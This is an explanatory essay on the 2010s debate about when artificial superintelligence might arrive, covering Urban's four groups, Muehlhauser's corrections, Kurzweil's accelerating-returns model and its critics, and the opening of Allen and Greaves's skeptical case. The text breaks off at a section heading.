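# The 2010s debate over when superintelligence would arrive, and Dreyfus's case that it might never

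## The question and how a 2015 essay sorted the answers

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the 2010s, people who wrote about ASI disagreed about when it would arrive. Some expected it within a few decades, because computing and other technologies had been growing exponentially. Others thought the problem was far harder, and others still held that the evidence didn't support any date with confidence. A few doubted that ASI would ever arrive, the best known of them being the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. He had been criticising artificial intelligence research since the 1960s, and his doubts had more to do with the nature of human intelligence than with the pace of technology.

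The AI of the time was narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task, such as playing chess or planning a driving route. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a machine about as capable as a human across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Surveys of experts often call roughly human-level AI "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), though the definition differs from survey to survey. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be more capable than either. People who think ASI would follow soon after AGI usually cite the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve their own successors, each generation faster or further than the last.

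The statistician I. J. Good (1965) named that idea and made the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual activities would design better machines than humans can, and those would design better ones still. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us, according to a timeline of such ideas in Muehlhauser's (2012) *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) popularised "singularity" as the word for the period when machines drive change faster than humans can follow.

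How far a machine must surpass us to count as superintelligent is less clear than the definition suggests. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from a "strong" kind that thinks in ways we cannot. He observed that a dog's mind running at very high speed would probably never arrive at a human insight. The more dramatic claims about superintelligence usually depend on the strong kind, although Vinge thought most people discussing it pictured the weak kind.

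### What AI could do around 2015

For most of its early history the field relied on symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols by explicit rules. To make such a program recognise a cat, a programmer has to describe a cat in terms the machine can check. A neural network learns from examples instead. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a picture, passes them through layers of numerical connections and produces a guess. A training procedure compares the guess with the right answer, adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. Neural networks go back to the 1940s, and Good had expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". By 2015 their results had improved, as researchers trained networks with many layers on far more data, a method they called deep learning.

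Howard (2014), *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn*, conveys the excitement well. In this talk, transcribed by HopEnglish, Jeremy Howard, a former president of the machine-learning competition company Kaggle, described much of what had recently become possible. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2011 a deep-learning system had read German traffic signs about twice as well as people did. A Google network had learned to recognise cats from unlabelled YouTube videos. By 2014 the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest had fallen to six percent, which Howard said was better than human performance. Other results were weaker. People preferred a computer's caption for a photograph to a human's about one time in four, and the presenter of a live demonstration of English-to-Chinese speech translation admitted that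 it contained quite a few errors.

Howard told his audience that computers could now "understand" pictures and sentences, but his evidence was accuracy on particular tasks, and every system he listed was narrow AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, described the limits of such systems in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (Muehlhauser, 2015). Computers still lost to good human players at the board game Go, though he expected that to change soon. Despite billions of dollars of investment, no translation program was as good as a middling human translator, and he thought one would take at least another ten years. Apple's assistant Siri seemed to him to run on a long list of rules.

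### Urban's four groups

Muehlhauser was answering Tim Urban, a blogger who had published a two-part essay, *The artificial intelligence revolution*, on his site Wait But Why in January 2015. The essay reached far more people than the academic literature had. A reader who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the heading *The AI revolution*, noted that the first part already had 22,000 social media shares when the second came out, and expected the essay to be the standard popular introduction for the next few years.

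Urban asked how long it would be until the first machine reached superintelligence, and found four kinds of answer. Vinge, Howard, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy and, most famously, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it within the next few decades. They were the exponential optimists, a label that describes only their view of the date. They thought machine learning was on a curve that looks flat until shortly before it shoots upward.

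Urban contrasted these optimists with Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, the psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. These difficulty skeptics thought that people like Kurzweil had vastly underestimated the job, though they did not call superintelligence impossible. Kapor had bet Kurzweil $20,000 that there would be no AGI by 2030. Urban wrote that the optimists would compare the doubters to people who saw little in the internet in 1985. He added that the doubters might answer that each step toward intelligence is exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel out the exponential growth of the tools.

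The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom represented the timing agnostics, who thought that superintelligence might come soon or take much longer, and that neither side had grounds for certainty. Urban listed Dreyfus, the in-principle skeptic, last. According to Urban, Dreyfus thought the other three groups were naive to believe there was a threshold to cross, and that it was more likely nobody would ever achieve ASI.

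It is a useful map, and a loose one. The works on Wait But Why's reading list were written over more than twenty years, for quite different occasions: Vinge's is a conference paper, Joy's a magazine article, Howard's a talk about recent advances in machine learning. For Dreyfus, Urban lists *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of a book that first came out in 1972. It is older than anything he lists for the other three groups, so it cannot be a reply to them. (Dreyfus did write about the singularity in 2012, but that article is not on the list.)

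### Whether, when, and whether to want it

Urban's list also combines the questions of whether superintelligence will ever come and when. Dreyfus has a view on the first, the optimists and the difficulty skeptics have views on the second, and Bostrom has a view on how sure anyone can be. Urban took up the question of whether superintelligence would be a good thing separately, with a chart that had a "Confident Corner" for the cheerful and an "Anxious Avenue" for the worried. Reading his first group as enthusiasts and the rest as pessimists would be wrong in almost every respect.

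The first question is whether superintelligence is possible. Vinge, one of the optimists, wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, because the military and economic advantages of each step are too great for any law to hold back. But he allowed that there might never be a singularity if the physicist Roger Penrose or the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against thinking machines, was right. He allowed the same if single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed, in which case the hardware of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Hardware progress would then level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work it needed.

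People in this debate can easily talk past each other, as Kurzweil and Searle did in 1998. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, describes sitting with them in a hotel bar. Kurzweil said that technology would accelerate and that we would become robots or merge with them. Searle said that this couldn't happen, because the robots couldn't be conscious. That is a serious objection to Kurzweil's hope of living on inside a machine. But it doesn't rule out ASI, at least as defined above, because the definition concerns performance and a machine with no inner life could meet it.

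The optimists disagreed about timing more than their shared label suggests. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expected AGI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Joy wrote only that coming advances in computing power seemed to make an intelligent robot possible by 2030, which is mostly a claim about hardware. Goertzel called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", and by 2009 he was telling an audience that seven years were left, but The New Atlantis (2009) noted that it had been ten years only "if we really tried". Howard gave no date for superintelligence, but he said that in five years computers would be off the chart he had drawn to compare their abilities with ours.

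These are different kinds of claim, and they can be wrong independently. If 2016 passes without a singularity, that counts against Goertzel's prediction only if somebody really tried to bring one about. The hardware Joy predicted could arrive on time without anyone knowing what to run on it.

Of the five people in Urban's "soon" group, only Kurzweil and Goertzel were plainly looking forward to superintelligence. Joy is the clearest example of someone who thought it might come soon but didn't welcome it. He had spent his career on software and chips without ever feeling that he was designing an intelligent machine, which had always seemed very far off. Until 1999 he had believed that chips would stop improving at their usual rate around 2010. Then he learned of progress in building circuits from single molecules, and concluded that the trend could continue for another thirty years. By 2030,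 he now thought, there might be machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He saw it as a small step from there to robots that could make improved copies of themselves, and wrote that he felt very uncomfortable that he might be working on tools for "the technology that may replace our species". Vinge thought that human extinction was one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. Howard worried about jobs, because more than 80 percent of employment in much of the developed world was in services, the work he thought computers had just learned to do.

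Urban had drawn the residents of Anxious Avenue as torn between a wonderful outcome and a terrible one. Muehlhauser replied that many of them were more pessimistic than that, and were roughly 65 to 85 percent confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction.

### What Muehlhauser corrected

Muehlhauser generally agreed with Urban, and much of his May 2015 reply consists of small corrections. A few of them change the description of the four groups.

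Urban had written that the world advanced faster between 1985 and 2015 than in the thirty years before. Muehlhauser noted that this is heavily disputed. It may be true of information technology but not of energy or transport, and he named several writers, including the economists Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon, who argue that innovation in general has slowed. He added that most of Urban's essay does not depend on the point. That seems right, but the dispute is a bigger problem for some of the optimists, who relied on this growth in their forecasts. Vinge based his forecast largely on computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so a slowdown in aircraft or power stations does little to weaken it. But Kurzweil claimed a law of technological progress as a whole, so such a slowdown matters a good deal to his argument.

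Urban and Muehlhauser disagreed about what progress in narrow AI shows. Urban thought every advance was a step toward AGI. Muehlhauser expected most to be dead ends, with methods doing well at first, then stalling and being replaced by different ones, as had happened throughout the field's history. If Muehlhauser was right, a list of successes like Howard's is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive until somebody can say which of the methods will keep working.

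Muehlhauser also gave a less dramatic account of the intelligence explosion. Urban had said most models for getting to AGI relied on self-improving machines. Muehlhauser thought human engineers would do most of the work up to AGI, and self-improvement would matter mainly for the step from there to superintelligence. Almost nobody in 2015 was working directly on self-improvement, because it was too far beyond what anyone could do. Only a minority of experts expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to be very quick. Urban had imagined a machine going from human level to 170,000 times human intelligence in ninety minutes. Muehlhauser pointed out that learning often means waiting for something slow to happen in the world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer.

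The correction most relevant to Dreyfus concerns how many people shared his doubts. Urban had been surprised that Kurzweil's critics mostly granted that his future was possible. Muehlhauser replied that Urban had been listening to futurists, and that most AI scientists, and most people with doctorates, would probably say such things obviously can't happen. Muehlhauser was guessing, without a survey, and he was talking about Kurzweil's whole vision, including immortality, so his reply doesn't show that most AI scientists in 2015 thought ASI impossible. Still, Urban named only one person in his fourth group, which surely made it look smaller than it was.

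### Two camps instead of four

Ten years later the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divided the field differently. Their "transformationalists" think that AGI is on the way and will change society profoundly. Their "skeptics" doubt that AI can or will do so. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists such as Vinge and Kurzweil treat the change as inevitable, while Bostrom, a weak one, calls it likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. Weak skeptics such as the physicist Theodore Modis are willing to forecast the distant future but use other curves. Modis thinks growth that looks exponential will flatten into an S-shape. Strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden think such distant forecasts are meaningless or not worth making. Like Urban, Fisher and Severini treat whether the change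 would be good or bad as a separate question, but they don't address it.

Fisher and Severini classify the agnostics differently from Urban. Urban put Bostrom in the middle, between the people who said soon and the people who said late. Fisher and Severini put him with Kurzweil, because he takes the arrival of superintelligence seriously enough to plan for it. They put Boden, who also says that nobody can know, at the far end of the other camp. People who agree that nobody can know the date can therefore hold opposite attitudes, which Urban's third group hides. The two-camp scheme hides a different distinction, because its strong skeptics include both Searle, who argued that machines cannot have minds, and people who merely distrust long-range forecasts. Anyone interested in Dreyfus needs those two positions kept separate.

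Fisher and Severini argue that the debate comes down to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we could recognise it, over what span of time it makes sense to predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stall. They think none of the answers can be scientifically proven. That is too strong for the debate as a whole, though it may be true of the grandest claims, such as Kurzweil's curve that begins at the Big Bang. Vinge named a range of years, Kapor and Kurzweil wrote down the terms of their bet, and a claim that computers cannot do a particular thing can be refuted by a computer that does it.

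## The case that exponential growth brings it soon

Ray Kurzweil made the fullest case for an early date, first in a long essay and then in a book. In the essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that most people expect the coming decades to bring change at the pace they are used to, an assumption he called the "intuitive linear" view. The mistake is natural because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line and we remember recent years best. Kurzweil thought the record supported a "historical exponential" view, in which the pace of change keeps rising.

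Linear growth adds the same amount each year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Kurzweil liked to illustrate the difference with the inventor of chess, who asked the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board, the emperor owed about four billion grains, or one large field's worth. By the last square he owed 18 million trillion, which would take rice fields covering twice the surface of the Earth. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance between the Second World War and 2001, which put computers just into the second half of the board. The comparison assumes that performance will keep doubling through all 64 squares.

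Kurzweil also estimated that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that it needed a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said this would take only 25 years. His figures are a little high because he seems to count each decade at the rate it reaches by its end. If the rate rises smoothly, the century brings nearly 15,000 years of progress, and the first hundred years' worth takes 30 years, though the difference hardly matters for such a loose claim. A bigger problem is that there is no unit for measuring progress, so nobody can check whether the rate has doubled.

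Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, restated the claim as twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and another twenty in the seven years after that. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, a passage he cut from a book for space, objects that this soon becomes absurd if taken literally. But if the rate of progress doubles every decade, the next twenty years' worth would take about four and a half years and the twenty after that nearly three and a half, and the series never reaches a final date. If the intervals kept halving instead (14, 7, 3.5 and so on), they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028.

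### Curves that take over from each other

Kurzweil explained the rising pace with his law of accelerating returns. Inventors use the best methods of one stage to create the next, as when engineers design new computers with existing ones, so each stage arrives sooner than the last. People also invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Kurzweil applied the law to the whole history of life. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the great changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and he thought that by 2001 a comparable shift took only a few years.

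His best evidence comes from computing. Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by how much computing speed $1,000 would buy, in constant dollars. They fall into five "paradigms", or basic ways of building a computer: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of the Second World War, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. On a chart whose vertical axis multiplies by ten at each step, exponential growth makes a straight line, but Kurzweil's line bent upward because growth was speeding up. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

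Kurzweil accepted that progress with any one method follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then very fast, then flat as the method nears its limit. In his account, the long exponential is a chain of these S-curves. In *The Singularity*, a talk published by the website Edge, he gave the example of vacuum tubes, which manufacturers kept shrinking until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum. Transistors then replaced them. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. Engineers would then move to a sixth paradigm, which he thought would be circuits built in three dimensions.

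The usual objection is that exponential growth always exhausts some resource. Rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answered that technology depends mostly on its own tools, which keep improving, and on human ingenuity and changing markets, which keep supplying new options. Matter and energy do set a limit, but by his models we won't approach it this century. His answer is reasonable, but computing has moved from one underlying technology to another only four times, which is little evidence that the next replacement will be ready on time. Theodore Modis, a physicist who expects apparent exponentials to flatten, can accept all of Kurzweil's past data and still disagree with his forecast.

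### The equations

Kurzweil's model has three quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. The solution is W = W₀·exp(C₁C₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. Power also grows exponentially, at the same rate.

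That gives a constant doubling time, while the doubling time on Kurzweil's chart gets shorter. So he adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and lets it grow exponentially too: N = N₀·exp(bt). New knowledge now depends on the total amount of computing, which is spending multiplied by power per unit of cost, so dW/dt = C₂NV. If a stands for C₁C₂N₀, this becomes

dW/dt = a·exp(bt)·W

To solve it, divide both sides by W and integrate from the start to time t. The left side gives the logarithm of W/W₀ and the right side gives (a/b)(exp(bt) − 1), so

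W = W₀·exp((a/b)(exp(bt) − 1))

This is a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. If spending stays flat, b shrinks to zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary exponential.

In the 2001 essay Kurzweil wrote the answer differently, as V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and called that a double exponential. It isn't one. Raising a power to a power only multiplies the exponents: (2^3)^4 is 2^12, whereas 2^(3^4) is 2^81. His expression has t squared in the exponent, so its growth rate rises along a straight line and not exponentially. He had the right form by the time of *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book. The slip does no harm to his dates either, because he took them from a separate formula that he had fitted to the data, and that one is a true double exponential. The calculations per second that $1,000 buys are

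10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2000, 3.4 is raised to the power of 1, so the full exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, and 10^9.4 is about 2.5 billion. For 2023, 3.4^1.23 is about 4.5, so the full exponent is just over 16. The doubling times below follow from the slope of the same curve.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
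| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8 months |

A more serious problem than the algebra is that the fitted formula and the model meant to explain it together imply a level of early spending that can't be right. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending, and in the formula, that growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. Spending on computing should therefore also have risen only 3.4-fold during the twentieth century, or about 1.2 percent a year. Kurzweil put it at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would mean roughly $300 billion a year a century earlier, when the leading machines were census tabulators. The model can be rescued if each calculation contributed far less to new knowledge in 2000 than in 1900, but Kurzweil treats that contribution as a constant, and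 a skeptic would expect it to fall sharply. The curve may well describe the twentieth century, but the model doesn't explain it and so gives little extra reason to extend it through the twenty-first.

The outcome also depends heavily on the first assumption, that power is proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil called it conservative, because separate inventions often multiply each other's effects. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) had already tried similar equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. He found that growth is only exponential if power is proportional to knowledge, but reaches infinity at a definite date if power grows as the square of knowledge.

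### From computing power to a date

A curve gives a date for AGI only if AGI becomes possible at some level on it. Kurzweil used the computing capacity of the human brain as that level. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by an average of 10³ connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The fitted curve reaches that level in late 2023, and Kurzweil gave the date as around 2023.

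The estimate is rough, and he revised it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* takes 10¹⁶ as enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does, and about 10¹⁹ as the requirement for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection. He kept the lower figure and the 2023 date. On his formula, the higher figure would move the date only to 2031, because exponential growth would make up a thousandfold error in the target in eight years. The delay stays that short only if the growth continues at that pace. If computing power doubled every two years from then on, the same error would delay the date by twenty years.

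From 2000 onward, Kurzweil counted calculations of the kind that neural networks use, which he assumed were at least a hundred times cheaper than those of an ordinary processor. He estimated that this assumption brought his forecast forward by about six years.

Kurzweil thought computing power was necessary but not sufficient for intelligence, a point critics sometimes overlook. He had several ideas about where the software would come from, and found copying the brain's design the most compelling. Researchers could freeze a dying person's brain, preferably just before death, and image it one very thin slice at a time. Scanners that work from outside the skull were getting sharper, and he thought that by about 2030, robots the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries and record every connection from close up. Engineers would then work out what each region does and write programs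 to do the same. His example was Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system, which followed five parallel pathways from the ear and could locate and identify sounds in real time, with many of the properties of human hearing.

In *A singularity q + a* (2005), Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning was roughly doubling every year, that researchers already had models of a couple of dozen regions, and that it was conservative to expect effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. Some of these steps are weaker than others. A scanner with twice the resolution gives researchers more data, but they don't necessarily understand twice as much. Kurzweil also argued from the small size of the genome, as he would again in his dispute with Paul Allen.

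The second source was machine learning. Kurzweil expected researchers to use large neural networks, along with other methods, to teach computers to understand language. He thought computers would read on their own by the second decade of the century, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. Engineers later built language models in a way much closer to this plan than to the brain-scanning one, although Kurzweil gave this plan far less space.

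Kurzweil's other point was that machines can share what they learn. His own team had spent years training one research computer to recognise continuous speech, exposing it to thousands of hours of recordings and correcting its errors. Anyone else could then load the trained patterns in seconds. A person who has learned French can't pass it on that way. Kurzweil thought that a human-level machine could get through a twenty-year education in a few weeks or days and then pass it on to other machines, so he was sure that a machine that reached the human level would quickly go beyond it. This is a good argument that machines would gain breadth and speed. It is a weaker argument for the strong kind of superintelligence that Vinge described, because a great many fast, well-read minds might still not differ in kind from ours.

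### 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, when he expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell them apart. In Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics*, he recalled that his first book had put the date between the early 2020s and the late 2030s, and that he settled on 2029 in 1999. In the Edge talk he had remembered the first range as 2020 to 2050. Both ranges include 2029, and he chose the original range before he worked out most of the equations. He expected the hardware to be cheap by about 2023, leaving the remaining years to develop the software.

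Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reconstructs the calculation from his book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world would spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. That matches Kurzweil's estimate for all of humanity, which assumed ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He didn't count this as the singularity because he thought the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. He chose 2045 because, by the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and a year's production would be a billion times the human total.

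It is hard to see what justifies that threshold. AI Impacts likewise objects that if machines equal to the whole human race would not transform the world in the early 2030s, Kurzweil needs to explain what changes when they are a billion times as powerful. The calculation also leaves out software, and although he argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, he never compared its pace with that of hardware. Even the hardware would arrive slightly after 2045, since his own appendix has $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second in about 2049. So 2045 is a much less secure prediction than 2029, which at least refers to a test that a machine can pass or fail.

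### How the other optimists argued

Vinge's 1993 forecast also relied on the growth of hardware, but not on a law that extended back to the first cells. By 2010 he was putting more weight on the number of ways the singularity could happen. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept his original window of 2005 to 2030 and listed four routes: AI, tools that extend individual human minds, large numbers of people working through computer networks, and tiny networked sensors and processors spread throughout the environment. Work on these routes felt to him like "not a trend, but an avalanche". He said that hundreds of thousands of researchers were involved, many without knowing that they were part of the enterprise.

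Vinge's argument from four routes to superintelligence is in some ways better than Kurzweil's, because one route can fail without the others failing. But the routes may share an obstacle. If they all need a theory of intelligence that nobody has, four routes are not much more likely to succeed than one. Vinge also couldn't get a date from a list of routes, so he still based his dates on the hardware trend he had used in 1993.

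Vinge also noticed that the optimists imagined transitions of very different lengths. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he used Kurzweil's new book as an example of a "soft takeoff", which takes years and whose beginning and end people might argue about, as opposed to a sudden "hard takeoff".

Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, expected human-level AI in one to two decades, earlier than the average in the expert surveys he cited, which was around the middle of the century. He agreed with Kurzweil about chains of S-curves but emphasised breakthroughs, discoveries that redirect most of a field's effort after a period of step-by-step progress. He also expected the gap between human-level AI and the singularity to be significantly shorter than sixteen years. His reasoning is harder to turn into a date than Kurzweil's because breakthroughs don't come at regular intervals.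 He admitted that we can't know exactly when human-level AI will emerge, a position close to Bostrom's. His estimate of one to two decades is best read as the judgement of someone who was trying to build human-level AI.

Jeremy Howard's talk made a short extrapolation from a few years of machine learning results and offered no theory of history. But those results were about software, the part of the case for which Kurzweil had the least evidence in 2001.

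### Is it a law?

Kurzweil's claim about computing should be tested separately from his claim about everything since the first cells. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) devised a check that distinguishes the two fairly well. It involves imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the supposed law would still have held. If it would have failed, either the law or the ordinary understanding of history is wrong.

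The broad law, as Kurzweil stated it in his 1999 book, is implausible. A meteor impact or a nearby gamma-ray burst could have delayed the evolution of life by millions or billions of years. The ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, or a second, worse Black Death might have brought down the European nations before the Renaissance. Small, isolated populations can lose technologies they once had. Anyone who believes that a law fixes the pace of all this must reject much of what biologists and historians think about chance. Armstrong and his coauthors searched for an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law and found none. They concluded that it was "almost certainly in error" and best seen as a literary device.

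Kurzweil could reply that he was describing a tendency. In each of these alternative histories, better tools would still have helped people make better tools, and progress might still have sped up, but on different dates. That reply seems plausible, but it keeps the law only by giving up the timetable that made it useful to forecasters.

The narrower claim holds up much better. Armstrong and colleagues could think of few plausible histories in which technological civilisation lasted for the past fifty years but computing failed to grow exponentially. The trend had continued through changes in materials and design, so removing any one invention probably wouldn't have stopped it, though they accepted that it might need a free market. They presented their check as a new method that still needed refinement. It depends on the imagination of whoever applies it, and a trend that would have survived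 most accidents of the past can still reach a physical limit.

Kurzweil explained this regularity by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the laws of thermodynamics can be used to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. Similarly, he said, forecasters can't tell which company or design will win but can anticipate what information technology as a whole will be able to do. The comparison is not very close, because chip companies are far fewer than the molecules in a gas and they know about Moore's law. Kurzweil mentions that Randy Isaac, the head of basic science at IBM, regarded the law as a set of industry expectations and goals. If Isaac was right, the curve is smooth partly because people worked to keep it smooth, and it would last only as long as they could afford to continue.

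Kurzweil's choice of curves may also have biased his evidence. His 2005 book had more than forty graphs, covering computer memory, DNA sequencing, internet traffic and much else. If he chose technologies because they had grown exponentially, the graphs can't show that technology in general does. The 49 computers were famous ones, and a machine may become famous because it was unusually fast for its price. Such a selection would tend to leave out energy and transport, where Muehlhauser thought the evidence for acceleration was doubtful. Kurzweil answered that information technology will eventually underlie everything of value, so the slower fields will speed up too. But that is another forecast, so it can't serve as evidence for the first.

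### "Always near"

The choice of data matters most in Kurzweil's chart *Countdown to Singularity*, which plots how long ago each major event in the history of life and technology happened against the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall along a straight line towards the present. Some of that slope comes from the way the chart works. The gap between an event and the next one can't be longer than the time since the first event, so an event from ten years ago can have a gap of at most ten years. Recent events therefore have short gaps whatever the true pace of history, and people also tend to remember recent events in more detail.

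The writer Kevin Kelly attacked the chart in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, part of The Technium, a book he was writing online. Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present, and when the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, it seemed to put the singularity in 2006. Kelly pointed out that someone drawing the same chart in 1800 would have found the singularity due in 1800. A logarithmic scale of years before the present puts the present infinitely far along the axis, so the line always falls towards the date when the chart is drawn.

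Kelly argued that ordinary charts have a similar problem. If we draw an exponential on ordinary axes, the last part looks almost vertical. If we extend the curve by ten years and redraw it to fit the page, that part looks nearly flat and a new, almost vertical part appears at the end. On this view, the singularity is an illusion that always appears just ahead of us. Kelly had other objections, including doubt that human minds are clever enough to build cleverer ones, but his title refers to this one.

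Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed with much of Kelly's criticism. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", for the reasons Kelly had given, and said that the chart showed only that paradigm shifts had accelerated. He argued that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear, and even then has to show that new paradigms will be available to support it. He also said that he had never meant the singularity to be a point of infinite growth. He compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer has difficulty seeing.

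His main reply was that a smooth curve can still have dramatic consequences. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and this changed ordinary life, even though the two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic chart.

Kelly was right about the shape of the curve, because the position of its "knee" depends on how one draws the axes. Kurzweil had used the phrase "knee of the curve" a year earlier for the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and his reply to Kelly leaves little room for it. He conceded slightly more than he had to, since his double exponential gets steeper even on a logarithmic chart. But the objection doesn't affect a forecast of when the curve will reach a particular level. For the internet,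 that level was roughly the point at which most people's friends and shops were online, and for AGI it was Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second, together with the software to use them.

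## The case that the problem is far harder than the optimists think

Even if computers reached Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ calculations per second on schedule, someone would still have to develop the software. Some skeptics thought this would take far longer than he allowed. Mitch Kapor bet money on it, but the best-known argument came from Paul Allen, who had founded an institute for brain science, and his colleague Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published by MIT Technology Review in October 2011. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a technology writer who sided with Allen, quoted the article at length on his blog (2015) and called it the most thoughtful counter-argument he had seen.

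Allen and Greaves argued roughly as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs much smarter software as well as faster hardware.
2. That software has to come from a scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from AI researchers who build it from scratch.
3. Each of these routes requires knowledge of cognition that nobody has yet, and such knowledge gets harder to extend the further research goes.
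4. Discoveries of this kind don't arrive on a reliable exponential schedule.
5. So the singularity is very unlikely to come by 2045.

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves supposed that the singularity might happen one day, but expected that at the end of the century "we will still be wondering if the singularity is near".

Kurzweil agreed with the first premise, so the dispute is about the other three. Allen and Greaves thought the brain-science route would require more than a map of the brain's physical structure. Researchers would also need to know how the brain reacts and changes, and how billions of neurons working in parallel produce consciousness and original thought. Allen and Greaves didn't think the history of neuroscience suggested this knowledge would come quickly. The field's big discoveries had arrived irregularly, and some, such as neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself),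 had forced scientists to rethink things they had considered settled.

Allen and Greaves thought copying a brain wouldn't avoid the problem, because even a good scan would leave out how the parts behave. In an example that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* took from their article, they compared the scan to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which doesn't show how the bird flies.

Allen and Greaves thought researchers trying to build AI from scratch had been working in the wrong order. Children learn general knowledge of the world first and add specialised knowledge later. AI researchers had started with systems that knew a lot about narrow areas and hoped to combine them into something general, mostly without success. A chess program couldn't use its skill to play other games, and a medical program with vast knowledge of the body couldn't work out that a tightrope walker must have a good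 sense of balance. They did concede that Watson's performance on *Jeopardy!* showed some promise.

### The complexity brake

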